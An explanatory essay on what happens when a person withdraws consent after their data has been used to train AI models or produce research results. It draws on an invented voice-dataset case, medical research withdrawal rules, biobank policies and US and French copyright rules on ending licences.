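# Withdrawn consent and what has already been made from the data

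## What remains when someone withdraws consent

Withdrawing consent means ending a permission that was validly given. Volunteers in medical research can generally leave a study when they like, and several legal systems give people a similar right over their personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent at any time. India's data protection act requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting, according to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Honouring a withdrawal is simple while the data sits in a file that someone can delete. It gets harder once someone has used the data to make a derived artifact, which is something made from the data, such as an AI model or a published finding.

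Under the consent form for *HABIT* (2026), a video dataset for training robots to work around people, what the researchers delete depends on when a participant withdraws. If a participant withdraws before the dataset is released, the researchers delete all video of that person, along with backups and derived data. After release, they remove the person's recordings from every site they control within fourteen business days and exclude them from future versions and from their own training. They cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded, and the form warns participants of this. Removing the recordings after release also does not change any model trained on them before the request.

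### An invented example

In an invented case, a woman gives a company 200 recordings of her voice. She signs a form that clearly covers training speech models, publishing them and selling products based on them. The company combines her recordings with one million from other people and trains a model that reads text aloud. It then trains a version of that model further on new data (a fine-tune) for use in call centres. It also uses the model to generate artificial recordings for training other software (a synthetic speech set) and audio clips that it sells to customers. Finally, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run it. On day 400, she withdraws her consent.

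The company filed the woman's 200 recordings under her account number, so it can find and delete them all within the hour. An organisation that kept no identifying details could not do this. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that organisations need not keep such details merely so that people can withdraw later, provided that they told people so and people agreed. Even after the company deletes the woman's recordings, the model, the fine-tune, the synthetic speech, the clips and the downloaded weights will still exist.

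### How training turns recordings into weights

A speech model of this kind is a neural network, a mathematical function with a fixed structure and a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives an example with only two adjustable numbers, in which a firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. The firm starts with a guess that may be no better than random, Sales = 2 × Advertising + 5000. It compares the predictions with past records, adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, and arrives at something like Sales = 50 × Advertising + 7500. The finished formula contains none of the sales records, although every record influenced it.

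Training a network with billions of weights works the same way, in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly that way. The new weights are w − η·g, where w is the old weights, g is the slope of the average error on that batch, and η is a small step size.

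In the Copyright Office's example, training on a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" shifts the weights so that "people" becomes a more likely continuation of "There are few". A sentence from a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights sadder" shifts them towards "sights". After millions of such sentences, the weights are a compromise among them, and no single sentence accounts for the result. The CNIL calls the contribution of each item "diffuse" and notes that researchers are still working on ways to trace it.

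Suppose the company runs through all 1,000,200 recordings ten times, in batches of 100. That makes about 100,000 steps, and the woman's recordings take part in at most 2,000 of them. In a typical one of those, the software averages the effect of one of her recordings with the effects of 99 others. But each step starts from the weights that the previous step left, so her recordings slightly affect every later step. The company cannot simply subtract her contributions at the end, because the other steps would have gone slightly differently without them. This is the main reason it is hard to remove one person's data from a finished model.

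A few systems avoid the problem. The parameters of a support vector machine, an older and simpler type of model, explicitly include some of the training examples. A chatbot that searches a database while it answers leaves the records there intact. The CNIL points out that in such cases an operator can find a person's data and act on it directly.

### Memorisation

A training example usually has only a diffuse effect on a model, but some leave much more behind because the model memorises them. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a specific piece of training data as memorised when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. The paper distinguishes memorisation from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces one whether or not anybody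 wanted it. Memorisation arises during training and remains a property of the weights even if nobody ever types the prompt that would reveal it.

Two examples illustrate what counts as memorisation. Researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and got a grainy but unmistakable copy of a photograph from its training set, which is memorisation. Another user asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, and got a recognisable Darth Vader in a scene that no training image showed. This is not memorisation, because the model combined general features into something new.

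If the speech model can reproduce one of the woman's recordings, with the same hesitation and the same car passing outside, it has memorised that recording. If it reads out a sentence she never spoke, in a voice her friends would take for hers, it has memorised nothing in this sense, though she may well mind this more. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) stress in *Can AI be Consentful?* that someone who agrees to voice sampling cannot foresee everything a synthetic version of the voice might say.

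How much a model memorises varies considerably between models and with the method of measurement. Lawyers and computer scientists also disagree about what memorisation means for copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under US copyright law. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reply that a model can encode information about its training data without being a stored copy of it.

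### From the recording to the published result

The table lists what can come from one person's data, roughly in order of distance from the original. It starts with the stored copy, which is the data itself. The company in the example has made five of the eight items. The other three, the voiceprint, the distilled model and the research paper, could easily come about.

| Artifact | What it is | In the woman's case |
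|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | The data itself, or a duplicate | Her 200 files and the company's backups |
| Embedding | A list of numbers that software computes from one item so as to compare it with others | A voiceprint that picks her out among other speakers |
| Model | A function whose weights come from training on many items | The speech model |
| Fine-tune | An existing model after further training on new data | The call-centre version |
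| Distilled model | A model that someone trains on the outputs of another model | A small speech model that a rival trains on the first one's audio |
| Synthetic data | Artificial records from a model that learned from real ones | The synthetic speech set |
| Output | What a model produces for a user | The clips sold to customers |
| Published result | A finding that rests partly on the data | An error rate in a research paper |

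The biggest difference is between the embedding and the model. A voiceprint concerns her alone, so the company can delete it as easily as a recording. From the model onwards, her contribution is mixed with everyone else's. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) states that a model is not equivalent to its training data. The model may have retained nothing recoverable from her files, and it may also produce statements about a person that appear nowhere in the data.

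The artifacts also tend to pass to other companies. After Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, the search company Perplexity trained them further into a model called Sonar, and the chip maker Nvidia made its Nemotron models from them. Fine-tuned models like these start from the original weights and inherit whatever those weights retain. A distilled model need not start from those weights or use any of the recordings; whatever it retains of her came through the first model's outputs. Grasshoff and colleagues call all such descendants "models in the dark" because companies in the chain rarely know of anyone more than one step away, and a person who wants to withdraw knows even less.

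The list is ordered by how many steps of processing separate each item from the original recordings, which is a poor guide to what matters to the person. A sold clip in a voice like hers is near the bottom but could embarrass her more than the model's weights will. An error rate in a paper, calculated from about 5,000 recordings for every one of hers, would barely change if the researchers recalculated it without her. The order is also not strictly linear, since the company could train its next model on the synthetic speech and start the sequence again.

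### Four situations that people confuse

The woman gave valid permission and then withdrew it. The company had her agreement for whatever it did before day 400. Other people who want their data out of a model may have a different complaint.

Some people never gave consent. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them, and police forces later used the resulting database. The people photographed have no consent to withdraw, so their complaint is about the collection itself and dates from when it began.

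In other cases a company exceeds a person's consent by using their data for something they did not agree to. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who records for audiobook narration, and a model built on the recordings that could make political endorsements in the actor's voice. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in recordings of brain activity, many of which were made before anyone thought of training large general-purpose models on them. It recommends that developers check the original consent terms and not use such datasets unless they obtain further authorisation or have a robust justification. Indian law treats model training as a new purpose that needs fresh consent, apart from a few uses listed in the statute. For certain legal grounds, the GDPR has a test of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The European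 Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, left national authorities to assess how that test applies to AI models.

Finally, a company may never have relied on consent. The GDPR also allows a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, to rely on other grounds, such as its own legitimate interests or a task in the public interest. The person then has no consent to withdraw, but can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The controller must stop unless it has compelling and legitimate reasons to continue. Withdrawal is the stronger right, because the person needs no reason and the company cannot override it with reasons of its own. The legal ground a company chooses at the outset therefore affects how much a later refusal counts.

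The line between withdrawn and invalid consent is less clear than this suggests. The brain-data paper leaves open whether anyone can give informed consent to open-ended training, where nobody knows what the model will later do. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. If they are right, many people who think they are withdrawing consent never validly gave it, and they could demand more than a withdrawal would give them. The woman's form was clear about training, sale and publication, so her case avoids this doubt. It is the harder case, because the company did nothing wrong before day 400.

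### Four answers

One answer is that past results stand, because the company acted with permission, other people have relied on what it made, and a withdrawal applies only from the day she gives it. This has long been the approach to studies in research ethics. On this view, the company deletes her 200 files and uses them for nothing new, but it keeps the model, the fine-tune and the synthetic speech, and the customers keep their clips.

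The opposite view is that the company must also delete the model and anything it made from the model. Once training has finished, the company loses almost nothing by deleting the files, because their value is already in the weights. On this view, a right to withdraw that doesn't cover the weights is close to worthless. The case is strongest where a company obtained data wrongly, and regulators have ordered companies to delete models in such cases. Extending it to a company that had permission requires a further argument.

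A third position is that the company's duty extends only as far as her data does. The company has to deal with the model if someone can extract her recordings from it; otherwise, its duty ends with the files and the voiceprint. The CNIL holds a version of this position, since it applies people's rights to a model only when the model is not anonymous. Much then depends on what the model has memorised, and on whether engineers can remove one person's data without rebuilding the model.

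The last option is for the company to leave her out of the next model, or to pay her, without repairing the old one. Companies replace their models regularly, and removing 200 files from a million before a new round of training takes little work. The published weights stay public. If the company keeps selling audio from the old model, she gets a share of the money.

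## Why research ethics lets past results stand

The view that past results stand comes from medical research, where volunteers often leave studies. When someone leaves, the researchers stop examining and contacting that person, and they may keep the person's data out of new projects. They do not recalculate results they have already obtained. In drug trials, they must keep the person's records and go on analysing them.

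### The American rules

In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that the federal government conducts or funds. Researchers must tell volunteers that they may "discontinue participation at any time" without penalty, but the rule does not address data that researchers already hold when a volunteer leaves. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services that oversees the rule, addressed this in 2010 guidance. The guidance is not binding and predates the latest revision of the Common Rule, but OHRP says it still reflects its thinking.

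After a complete withdrawal, researchers must stop interacting with the person and stop collecting identifiable information about them from any source, including medical and school records. They may keep what they collected earlier and continue to analyse it, even if it identifies the person, as long as the analysis is part of the study plan an ethics committee approved. OHRP's example is a lung cancer trial with up to six monthly cycles of experimental chemotherapy, followed by scans and check-ups every six months for five years. A patient leaves after the second cycle because the side effects are unbearable. The researchers may ask whether the patient would still come for the scans. If the patient refuses, the researchers can still analyse the records from the first two months.

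OHRP arrived at this position by reading "participation" narrowly. Its 2008 draft, *Guidance on Important Considerations for When Participation of Human Subjects in Research*, shows the reasoning more clearly than the final text that replaced it two years later. Testing a tissue sample counted as participation even if researchers had collected the sample long before, so the testing had to stop when the person withdrew. Analysing the results of tests already run did not count, because it drew nothing new from the person's material.

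Researchers may choose to do more than this. For example, OHRP says that someone studying social networks in a community may agree to drop all data collected from a member who asks. A federal privacy rule (HIPAA) also covers health records. It lets patients revoke their permission in writing, except where the holder has already acted in reliance on it. In research, that exception allows further use of the records only as far as the integrity of the study requires.

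Trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as those of new medicines, leave no such choice. Under the policy that FDA (2008) describes as longstanding, the data already gathered stay in the study, whether the patient decided to leave or the investigator ended the patient's participation. The NIH, the government's medical research agency, tells its own researchers that they cannot remove such data. Under the University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, consent forms may not even offer removal as an option. (An IRB, or institutional review board, is the American name for a research ethics committee.)

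### Twenty erased patients

The FDA's reason for keeping data collected before a patient withdraws is that the trial would not be scientifically valid without them. Suppose a trial gives an ineffective drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 40 people in each group recover. Then 20 of the treated patients who did not recover withdraw because the drug gave them side effects and no benefit, and the researchers erase their data. The treated group now has 40 recoveries among 80 patients, or 50%, against 40% on placebo, so the drug appears to work.

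The distortion depends on who leaves. If 20 treated patients left for reasons unrelated to their health, about 8 of them would have recovered, and the recovery rate would stay at 32 of 80, or 40%. In general, if r of n patients recovered and the data of w patients are erased, k of whom had recovered, the rate changes from r/n to (r − k)/(n − w). The two rates are equal only if k/w = r/n, meaning that the patients who left recovered as often as everyone else. Researchers can't count on this, because how patients feel is one of the main reasons they leave.

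The problem is worse in a larger trial. With 80 patients against 100, a gap of ten percentage points is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. If every figure were ten times as big, with 400 recoveries among 800 treated patients and 400 among 1,000 on placebo, chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten thousand trials. The regulator would then have what looks like strong evidence for a drug that does nothing. Erasing records can also hide harms. If five treated patients suffer liver damage, withdraw and have their records erased, the results would include only the other 95, with no liver damage among them.

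If the 20 patients leave before anyone has checked whether they recovered, their outcomes will be missing even if the researchers keep their records. But the records show that 20 outcomes are missing, so the researchers can report that the treated group's true recovery rate is between 40% and 60%. If they erase the records, they are left with a rate of 50% and no sign that any outcomes are missing. Missing outcomes are one reason to ask departing patients whether they will still come for check-ups, as OHRP recommends.

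A patient could fairly reply that erasing her own records is harmless, since removing one treated patient who did not recover moves the recovery rate only from 40% to 40.4%. The argument for keeping past results therefore works only for a rule that covers everybody. A rule that lets one patient erase her records also lets twenty do it, and those twenty may well have something in common that could bias the rate.

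### What the international declarations require

Doctors outside the United States look mainly to the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations. Its *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires researchers to tell volunteers that they can withdraw at any time without reprisal, and a patient's decision to leave must never affect their care. The declaration has no provision on data already collected. For databases and sample collections with many future uses, it refers to a companion text.

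The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) comes closest to stating outright that past results may stand. People may ask at any time to have their identifiable data removed from a health database, and this "applies to future use". They lose this right once the database's keepers have made the data non-identifiable, and they must be told so before they consent. But the declaration also requires that individuals' rights prevail over the interests of science and other stakeholders, and someone who wanted more than an end to future use could cite this requirement.

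The World Medical Association is now revising the Declaration of Taipei. The programme of its *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026) was about the tension between consent and the common good, and included sessions on how Nordic countries justify their extensive use of health registries and on possible ethical safeguards beyond consent.

The right to withdraw from research has not always grown stronger. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces it back to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors. The code let people end an experiment only once they had reached a state in which continuing seemed impossible to them. Later documents dropped this condition, and in 2003 a UNESCO declaration on genetic data went much further, stating that researchers should handle a person's data and samples as that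 person wishes after withdrawal. But the 2009 epidemiology guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which represents biomedical scientists, left researchers free to refuse to remove stored data if they had made this clear at the outset. Melham and colleagues suggest that the right may have passed its "high watermark", partly for practical reasons, since nobody can withdraw one person's data from a published total.

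### What biobanks and trial protocols promise

A biobank stores biological samples and health information for many research projects to use. UK Biobank, which recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, lets participants choose how far to withdraw.

| Option | Contact with the participant | New information from health records | Use of existing data and samples in new research |
|---|---|---|---|
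| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Even a participant who chooses "no further use" cannot undo analyses that researchers have already done. The withdrawal options don't distinguish between a completed statistical analysis and a trained model that researchers still use. LifeGene in Sweden offers the same three levels of withdrawal. It also keeps a little information on people who leave, partly to study why they withdraw, much as a trial keeps its records but on a smaller scale.

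Other biobanks have slightly different rules. CARTaGENE in Canada stops giving researchers access to the data of anyone who withdraws, but leaves the data in current and completed studies. For bone marrow samples, Lucas, Tencerova and colleagues (2021), in *Guidelines for Biobanking of Bone Marrow Adipose Tissue and Related Cell Types*, recommend destroying the samples and associated data unless the data have already been used for research. They also recommend deleting the code that links the samples to the donor, and keeping only the consent form and the withdrawal letter.

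Some trials let patients erase far more than the FDA would allow. In a Danish trial of therapy for eating disorders, researchers ask people who leave whether they want their data deleted (Hansen, Ries and colleagues, 2025, *The Dialogue study*). The researchers may delete data on request until publication, as long as a code still links it to the person. Patients can no longer withdraw their data once the researchers have fully anonymised it or shared it in de-identified form. Like the other cut-offs, this one comes when the researchers can no longer tell whose data is whose or where it has gone.

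The researchers in the Danish trial accept a risk by allowing deletion. They plan to enrol 96 patients, 48 in each group. Hansen and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 70% of patients drop out of psychological treatment for eating disorders. If even the low figure applied here, about ten patients would leave each group. If most of those who left the treated group were doing badly and asked for deletion, the researchers would have a smaller version of the problem with the 20 erased patients.

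SWiFT Canada, a blood transfusion trial, compares whole blood with separate blood components for people with life-threatening bleeding from injuries, who are usually unable to consent. Staff enrol them without consent and tell them afterwards, through a bracelet, a letter on arrival at the hospital and another about a month later. Patients who object can stop future data collection, but the researchers keep a minimum set of de-identified data collected before then. Peddle, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials*, defend keeping this data because removing it could introduce bias and undermine safety monitoring. They note that the GDPR also has an exception for cases where erasure would seriously impair research.

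These patients never gave consent, so strictly speaking they are not withdrawing it. If the researchers may still keep the data, the bias argument rests on what would happen to future patients if the trial got the answer wrong, not on permission. That makes the research rule an awkward model for a company whose main defence is that it had permission.

### Who controls a donated sample

William Catalona, a prostate cancer surgeon, built up a large collection of blood and tissue samples at Washington University in St Louis. When he moved to Northwestern University in 2003, he wrote to the donors, and about 6,000 signed a form asking Washington University to release their samples to him. The university refused and went to court. In *Washington University v. Catalona*, a federal trial court and then, in 2007, an appeals court decided that the university owned the samples because they were a gift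 from the donors. The donors could stop taking part, but they could not make the university send the samples to someone else.

The case distinguishes a donor's power to leave from the power to decide what happens next to what she gave, and she can have the first without the second. For the woman in the invented example, the first would be like requiring the company to stop using her recordings, and the second like requiring it to hand the model over to her or to a company she prefers. The donors lost on the equivalent of the second claim, so the case is weak authority for ignoring a simple request to stop. It also concerned physical samples, which only one institution can hold at a time. Data and model weights can be in many places at once, so giving somebody a copy does not deprive the first holder of anything, and taking one copy back achieves little.

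### What the right to withdraw protects

The declarations include a right to withdraw from research but offer little justification for it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the right, and the answer affects whether it applies to data that researchers have already used.

If the right to withdraw is meant to protect people's bodies, it is strongest while the experiment is going on. A volunteer on a new drug cannot know in advance how it will feel, knows less than the researchers do, and may need to get out quickly. *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010), by G. Owen Schaefer and Alan Wertheimer, relies on considerations like these, including untoward bodily invasion. None of them applies with the same force to a blood pressure reading from last year. Stefan Eriksson and Gert Helgesson had drawn a sharper conclusion about biobanks in 2005. They argued that donors should need sufficient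 reasons to withdraw, because research on stored samples poses no direct physical risk to them.

Requiring donors to give good enough reasons would change the nature of the right to withdraw. Søren Holm has described the accepted version as "unconditional", with no need for explanation or justification. A right that depends on reasons is closer to the GDPR's right to object than to withdrawal of consent, and someone other than the donor has to judge her reasons. A donor may have no fear of a leak and simply not want to help with research on, say, the genetics of intelligence. On the bodily-risk view, it is hard to explain why she should get her way.

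Control better explains the right to withdraw. The Taipei declaration states that people are entitled to exercise control over the use of their data and material. On this view, a donor's claim is about use, so it continues after the sample is taken and lets her stop future use. The view doesn't settle whether people may use that control to give up the right to withdraw. Eric Chwang argued in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008) that they sometimes may. People can give up most rights, he reasoned, and none of the special features of research, such as intimate access to the body, shows that this right must be an exception. If Chwang is right, a volunteer could validly agree in advance that a trained model will stay in use whatever she decides later.

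Schaefer and Wertheimer think that a right to withdraw also bolsters public trust in research, and people may be more willing to join a study they can leave. But trust is also a reason to keep old data, since the public needs to be able to believe the results. In Peddle and colleagues' weighted survey of 1,000 Canadian adults, a majority agreed that data collected before a withdrawal should remain usable for research. The survey was about emergency trauma care, so it is weak evidence of whether the same people would accept a company keeping a commercial model of their voices.

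### From a finished average to a working model

Doctors can rely on a recovery rate published in a journal for decades without anyone opening a patient's file again. By contrast, the speech model in the invented example keeps producing new audio after the woman withdraws on day 400, and the company keeps charging for it.

Defenders of the past-results view can reasonably reply that a drug company also goes on selling a drug for years on the strength of a trial, and patients who left the trial cannot take their records out of the evidence or stop the sales. Doctors who prescribe the drug are using a finding, and few people would say they are using those patients' data. Running a speech model looks similar, because the software computes audio from the weights and never opens the woman's recordings. OHRP's old distinction supports the same conclusion, because running the finished model, unlike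 training another one on the recordings, would draw nothing new from them.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to the reasons for keeping data. The FDA makes companies keep trial records to preserve the evidence about a drug, because they could otherwise pass off a useless one as effective and profit from it. If the speech company rebuilt its model without the woman's 200 recordings, nobody would end up with a false belief about whether a treatment works. The company would lose time and money, which is fair to weigh, but the FDA's rule isn't there to protect the sponsor's budget.

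The bias argument does apply to tests of a model. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 patients and it is right about 900 of them. If 50 of the 100 misdiagnosed patients withdraw and the hospital erases their results, the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 94.7% even though the model has not changed. The hospital has the same reason to keep those results as researchers running a drug trial. The speech company also has this reason to keep the test results behind the error rate in its research paper.

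Other people also lose something when data is removed from a training set. If many speakers with the same accent withdrew, the next version of the model would probably work less well for that accent, and a medical model for a rare disease might have only 30 patients to learn from. But a biobank that honours "no further use" accepts this kind of loss, keeping the data of people who withdraw out of new studies even when it would be useful.

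Researchers who keep a volunteer's data also work under limits that the speech company doesn't have. OHRP lets them continue only with analyses that an ethics committee has approved. Melham and colleagues describe joining a biobank as consent to a system of governance, in which the donor trusts the biobank to decide who may use the samples and for what. A company that has published a model's weights can no longer decide who uses them or for what. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) also criticizes existing ethics committees, because they examine research too early and private companies might not submit their AI health research to them.

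How closely the woman's position resembles a trial volunteer's also depends on what she knew. OHRP recommends telling volunteers, before they sign, whether researchers will keep their data if they leave. Her form would support the company much more strongly if it had also said that any model trained before she withdrew would stay in use. Even then, Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons would count partly in her favour, because although she faces no bodily invasion, the company knows far more than she does about what the model can do.

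The research rules also differ on work in progress. Suppose she withdraws when the company is 60% of the way through a training run that passes over every recording ten times. In the four remaining passes, her 200 recordings would be used 800 more times. Under a policy like CARTaGENE's, her recordings would stay in, because the run is a current study. OHRP would allow the same if an ethics committee had approved the run. Under the Taipei declaration, those 800 uses are future uses, so the company would have to remove her recordings from the remaining batches, which would take one line of code.

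## What copyright law does with works made before permission ended

Copyright law has long dealt with a problem much like the speech company's. An author lets someone adapt a work, the adapter puts money and effort into the adaptation, and then the permission ends. Under American law, the adapter can usually keep using an adaptation made while the permission lasted, on the original terms, but cannot make a new one. This rule aims to be fair to both parties, while the rule for drug trials aims to protect future patients, so the copyright rule suits a commercial dispute better.

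US law calls an adaptation a derivative work, which GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines as any work "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, musical arrangement, film version or abridgment. Only the copyright owner may make derivative works or let others make them. An adapter who has permission gets a separate copyright, but only in the new material. A studio that films a novel owns the camera work and the new dialogue, while the novelist still owns whatever the studio took from the book. The studio therefore needs the novelist's permission for as long as it shows the film, unless the law gives it some other protection.

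### When an author can take a licence back

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. In the United States, whether the owner can take it back depends mainly on whether the licensee gave something in return. A paid licence is a contract, so the owner generally cannot end it early unless the contract allows this or the licensee seriously breaches it.

Courts disagree about whether authors can end a copyright licence that sets no end date. In *Rano v. Sipa Press* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a photographer could not end such a licence to a photo agency at will, because the Copyright Act lets authors end one only after 35 years. In *Walthal v. Corey Rusk* (1999), the appeals court in Chicago let a rock band, the Butthole Surfers, end its record label's licence at will.

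A copyright licence can be implied by conduct, without being written down. Larry Cohen commissioned special-effects footage for his horror film *The Stuff*, then refused to pay the full price for one shot. In *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), the court held that the effects company had given Cohen an implied licence by making the footage at his request and handing it over for use in the film. The company could therefore sue for the unpaid money but not for infringement. The same court later held that an implied licence becomes irrevocable once the licensee has paid for it. If the licensee has not paid, the owner can generally revoke it.

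Creative Commons licences let anyone reuse a work for free under stated conditions, and they are irrevocable. A photographer can stop offering a picture under such a licence, but people who already have the picture keep their rights as long as they follow the conditions. Someone who leaves out a required credit loses the licence automatically, but under version 4.0 they get it back if they correct the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. A person who appears in the picture has not agreed to these terms and may still have rights under data protection law.

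Copyright law therefore lets a person sell permission permanently. If the company paid the woman for her 200 recordings and the contract had no exit clause, copyright law might not let her revoke permission on day 400, although the GDPR would let her withdraw consent to the use of her personal data.

### Ending a grant after 35 years

Under section 203 of the U.S. Copyright Act, authors or their heirs can end grants that the author made from 1978 onwards, whatever the contract says. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203* explains that termination can take effect no earlier than 35 years after the grant, and that the author can give notice up to ten years ahead. If the grant includes the right to publish, the earliest date is 35 years after publication or 40 years after the grant, whichever comes first.

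The text on GovInfo covers transfers and nonexclusive licences, so an author could arguably end even a Creative Commons licence this way. It excludes works made for hire, such as those an employee creates on the job.

Congress gave authors this right because they often sell a work before anyone knows what it is worth, much as someone recording her voice cannot know how much a model trained on it will earn. Authors cannot give up the right in advance, as the insurer QBE notes in *Copyright Act §203*, although Chwang argued that research volunteers should sometimes be able to give up their right to withdraw.

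University of Iowa Pressbooks' *17 U.S.C. § 203* contains an exception for adaptations. A derivative work prepared under the grant before it ended may "continue to be utilized under the terms of the grant", but the adapter may not prepare other derivative works afterwards.

Suppose a songwriter licenses a song to a film studio on 1 June 1990 for 1% of the film's income. The studio records a new arrangement for the closing scene and releases the film in 1991. The songwriter can end the grant on any date from 1 June 2025 to 1 June 2030, with at least two years' notice. Once the grant ends, the studio can still show and stream the film and still owes the 1%, but it needs a new deal to record another arrangement for a sequel or put the song in a stage version. The songwriter can then license the song to a rival studio, which an exclusive 1990 licence would have prevented.

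### "Who's Sorry Now" and *Rear Window*

The parties in *Mills Music v. Snyder* agreed that the old adaptations could stay on sale but disputed who would be paid. Ted Snyder, who co-wrote the 1923 song "Who's Sorry Now", had assigned the rights to a publisher, Mills Music, which licensed record companies to record it. According to the judgment on FindLaw, the record companies paid Mills, which owed Snyder half. Congress later added 19 years to old copyrights and let authors' families reclaim them, with an exception worded like the one in section 203. Snyder's heirs gave notice in January 1978, according to the appeals court's opinion on Justia.

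The heirs then claimed all the royalties from the existing recordings, arguing that Mills no longer had any right to the half it had been keeping. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York sided with Mills in *Harry Fox Agency, Inc. v. Mills Music, Inc* (1982), but the appeals court sided with the heirs. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled for Mills by five votes to four, holding that the "terms of the grant" included its half share. The dissenters thought Congress meant to protect people who make and use derivative works, and Mills had only collected money from them. By the majority's reasoning, a firm that buys recordings from speakers and licenses them to AI developers could keep its share after the speakers' grants ended.

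In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the owner of a story's renewed copyright won against the owners of a film already made from it. Cornell Woolrich sold the film rights to several stories in 1945, and Alfred Hitchcock and the actor James Stewart later made one of them into *Rear Window*. Copyright then lasted 28 years and could be renewed for a second term. Woolrich had promised to renew and to give the buyers the film rights for the second term, but he died in 1968, before the renewal was due. His executor renewed the copyright and sold the rights to Sheldon Abend, a literary agent, for $650 plus 10% of any proceeds. The film's owners re-released it in 1983, and it earned more than $12 million.

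The Supreme Court ruled six to three for Abend. Woolrich could not pass on a second term that had not yet begun, so the buyers' permission had run out, and their own copyright covered only what the film-makers had added. The appeals court had nevertheless thought that banning the film would be a great injustice, and suggested that Abend receive money instead.

Congress relaxed the rule in 1992. Under the current law, as posted on CustomsMobile, existing derivative works can stay in use through the second copyright term if nobody registers a renewal claim in the last year of the first term.

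The two cases came out differently because Snyder's permission validly covered the recordings until the heirs ended it, while Woolrich's never covered the second term. The woman's position is closer to that of Snyder's heirs, because her form had no time limit and she ended the permission herself. If the form had allowed the company to use her recordings for only one year, *Stewart v. Abend* would be the better comparison, and the company would have had no permission from day 366.

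### The French rule

French law lets an author withdraw a work even after selling the rights and publishing it. Article L121-4 of the intellectual property code requires the author to compensate the buyer of the rights beforehand for any loss the withdrawal causes. An author who later decides to publish the work must first offer it to the same buyer on the original terms. In 1991 France's highest civil court held that authors may not use this right merely to get better pay. Software authors do not have the right unless their contract grants it.

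The right applies only against the buyer of the rights, so a reader who owns a copy of the novel can keep it. Making the author pay for the withdrawal makes the right less useful. If retraining the speech model without the woman's recordings cost €500,000, a French-style rule would require her to pay that amount before the company did anything, and almost nobody would. Leaving her out of the next model would cost almost nothing, so she might be able to afford that. Under the GDPR, people don't have to pay to withdraw consent, and the controller bears any resulting loss.

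### Whether a model is a derivative work

These rules apply directly to a model only if it is a derivative work of its training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2023), authors argued that Meta's LLaMA models were infringing derivative works because they could not function without what they had extracted from the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria called this "nonsensical" and saw no way to view the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. The authors also argued that everything the models wrote was a derivative work. He replied that they would have to show that the output resembled their books, even though Meta had copied the books in full for training.

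In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), by contrast, another judge in the same district let artists' claim about a model continue because they had plausibly alleged that it still contained protected parts of their pictures. The defendant seeking dismissal had downloaded and used the model but had not trained it.

The U.S. Copyright Office reconciled the two cases in its 2025 report by asking whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the particular work. It rejected both the music publishers' argument that a model is by nature an "agglomeration" of its training material, and therefore always a derivative work, and a technology trade group's argument that it never is. Rejecting both seems right given how much memorisation varies.

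No 2026 decision has settled the point. In April, Judge Trina Thompson let most of Getty Images' copyright claims against Stability AI go ahead (AI Law Wiki, *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026*, 2026). Another California judge refused to dismiss key claims against Nvidia (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, *AI Copyright Litigation Continues as NVIDIA Training Data Case Moves Forward*, 2026). When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, judges only consider whether the allegations, if true, would support it. Courts in London and Munich have reached different results on the separate question of whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work.

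For a developer that had permission when it trained the model, three results are possible:

- If the model retained nothing substantial from the work, it is not a derivative work, and the author has no copyright claim over its continued use.
- If it retained an adapted form of the work, the American exception would arguably let the developer keep using it without making new adaptations.
- If it retained a near-exact copy, the exception might not help, because it covers only derivative works. A publisher whose grant ends has to stop printing the novel itself, and by the same reasoning the developer might have to stop distributing the weights.

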